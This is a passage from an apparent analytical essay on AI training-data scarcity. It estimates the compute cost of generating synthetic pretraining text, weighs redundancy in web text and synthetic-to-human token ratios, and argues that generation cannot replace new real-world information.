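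The disclosed training runs are smaller than the roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that hardware was expected to allow in 2026 under the slowdown argument. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is a quarter of that, and most Claude models used less than a fortieth. Even at 240 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 200 trillion tokens, compared with 400 trillion for a run of 4 × 10²⁷. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If that continues, both the financial limit and the shortage of text will arrive later than in the slowdown argument.

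Generating text for the 2028 run would also take too little compute to be a serious obstacle. If the model reads the 100 trillion human tokens four times, it needs another 1,000 trillion tokens. A 30-billion-parameter generator that again processes four tokens for each one kept would use 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to supply them, or 0.5% of the run's compute.

If compute growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the ideal amount of text would grow only 18% a year, compared with a factor of about 2.2 at the present rate, so the shortage would worsen much more slowly. But compute used for generation would take longer to recover. With an R of 1, recovery would take about two years of growth, compared with five months at the present rate. Small generators would therefore be even more attractive than they are now.

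### Whether many similar texts count as new data

Many web documents teach the same thing, but token counts include all of them as new text. For example, thousands of pages explain how to change a tyre, and a model may learn the procedure from the first hundred. Another page is then close to a repeat, even if it shares no sentence with the others. If very large human datasets already contain this much hidden repetition, extra passes over them may help less than the experiments suggest, because the experiments used at most a few hundred billion tokens of unique text. Five synthetic versions of each page would add more repetition.

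The reply is that models keep improving with more human text despite this redundancy, because each addition also contains rare information. Suppose learning a fact takes a few hundred mentions, and a particular dialect word appears on one page per trillion tokens. A collection of 60 trillion tokens then has only 60 mentions, too few for a model to learn the word. More text of the same kind helps by adding mentions, even though it contains no new dialect words.

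By this reasoning, the value of generated text depends on what the generator starts from. Rewriting all 60 pages five times adds 300 mentions, which might be enough. A generator prompted for textbook chapters without a source would rarely use the word, and would instead produce more text about subjects the model has already learned. A developer could save compute by rewriting the pages with rare content many times and those about tyres not at all.

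The example 2030 run has 60 to 150 trillion unique human tokens and 500 trillion synthetic ones, or 3.3 to 8.3 synthetic tokens per human token. Experimental results differ on whether this is too many. In the larger test of Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, 2.5 synthetic tokens per human token gave better results than 5. In the smaller test, 7.5 was better than 10. Roberts and colleagues' best mixture for a 3-billion-parameter model had about 12.

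The example looks much worse with less human text. A developer who had only the 17.1 trillion tokens of Atlantic-CC, and trained on them four times, would need about 750 trillion synthetic tokens, or 44 per source token. Kim and colleagues saw the benefit level off at about 19 per source token. If the developer also trained on the synthetic text four times, the ratio would fall to 11, which is within the tested range, though the tests were at a tiny fraction of this scale.

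Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that pretraining continued to improve through GPT-6.2 Astra and a later internal model. An existing shortage of useful text would probably have flattened the loss curve. However, the loss was measured on computer code, where developers can generate new text and test it, so the figures are weak evidence about subjects such as history or medicine. OpenAI's chart also doesn't show how much of the training text was synthetic. Radar Digital adds that METR, an independent evaluator, found the loss falling four to ten times as fast in 2026 as in previous years, without an equal acceleration in capabilities.

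### Variety and verification as the limit

A third view is that developers will have enough compute to generate all the text they want but will struggle to make it varied and correct. Generating the 500 trillion tokens would take little compute, which supports the first claim. The decline in variety described earlier supports the second. Epoch AI, though optimistic overall, also acknowledges that when checks are imperfect, the quality of the text may stop improving no matter how much compute is used.

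Suppose 1% of a generator's attempts at hard problems are right, and a checker accepts every right solution but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 right solutions and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong. Ten times as many attempts would give ten times as many accepted solutions, but the same share would be wrong. To lower that share, the developer needs a better generator or a better checker.

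An exact checker would instead reject all 9,900 wrong solutions, leaving a kept fraction of 0.01. If all 500 trillion tokens came from such problems, with no prompts or discarded reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter generator would use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only 1.5% of the 2030 run. If the problems were hard enough to need a generator as large as the trained model, R would be about 20.

The ratio was even higher for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Epoch AI estimates that simulating games took about 100 times as much compute as training the network on them. The rules of Go determine the winner with certainty, so each game gave reliable information that no human had written down.

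Epoch AI suggests that checking is easier than generating in other cases too, since reviewing a research paper is usually easier than writing one. A reviewer can find a gap in the argument or an error in a calculation. But if the paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 400 patients, the reviewer can't confirm from the text that the patients existed, and evidence of the drug's effect still has to come from a trial.

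### Where more compute helps

Developers can use compute to make up for a shortage of text when the missing tokens would contain only what a computer can work out or restate. Examples include a new proof that Lean can check, a program that passes thorough tests, and the fifth version of a page from which the model has so far learned only half the facts. A developer can estimate R for each of these, and generating the tokens may take anywhere from 0.06% of the training run's compute to 20 times that compute.

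Generated text can't supply missing information about the world outside the computer, such as the yield of a new wheat variety, the grammar of a language with few written pages, or next year's court decisions. A developer still has to measure it, license records of it or pay people to write it down.

Many subjects need both generated text and new human data. A few thousand pages in a small language might let a generator write millions of exercises, translations and dialogues, and at the prices above the compute would cost little. But if those pages never mention a common verb, a model won't learn it from the exercises either. The first hour spent recording a speaker may then be more useful than any number of additional GPU-hours. A generator can then use the transcript in the same way as the original pages.
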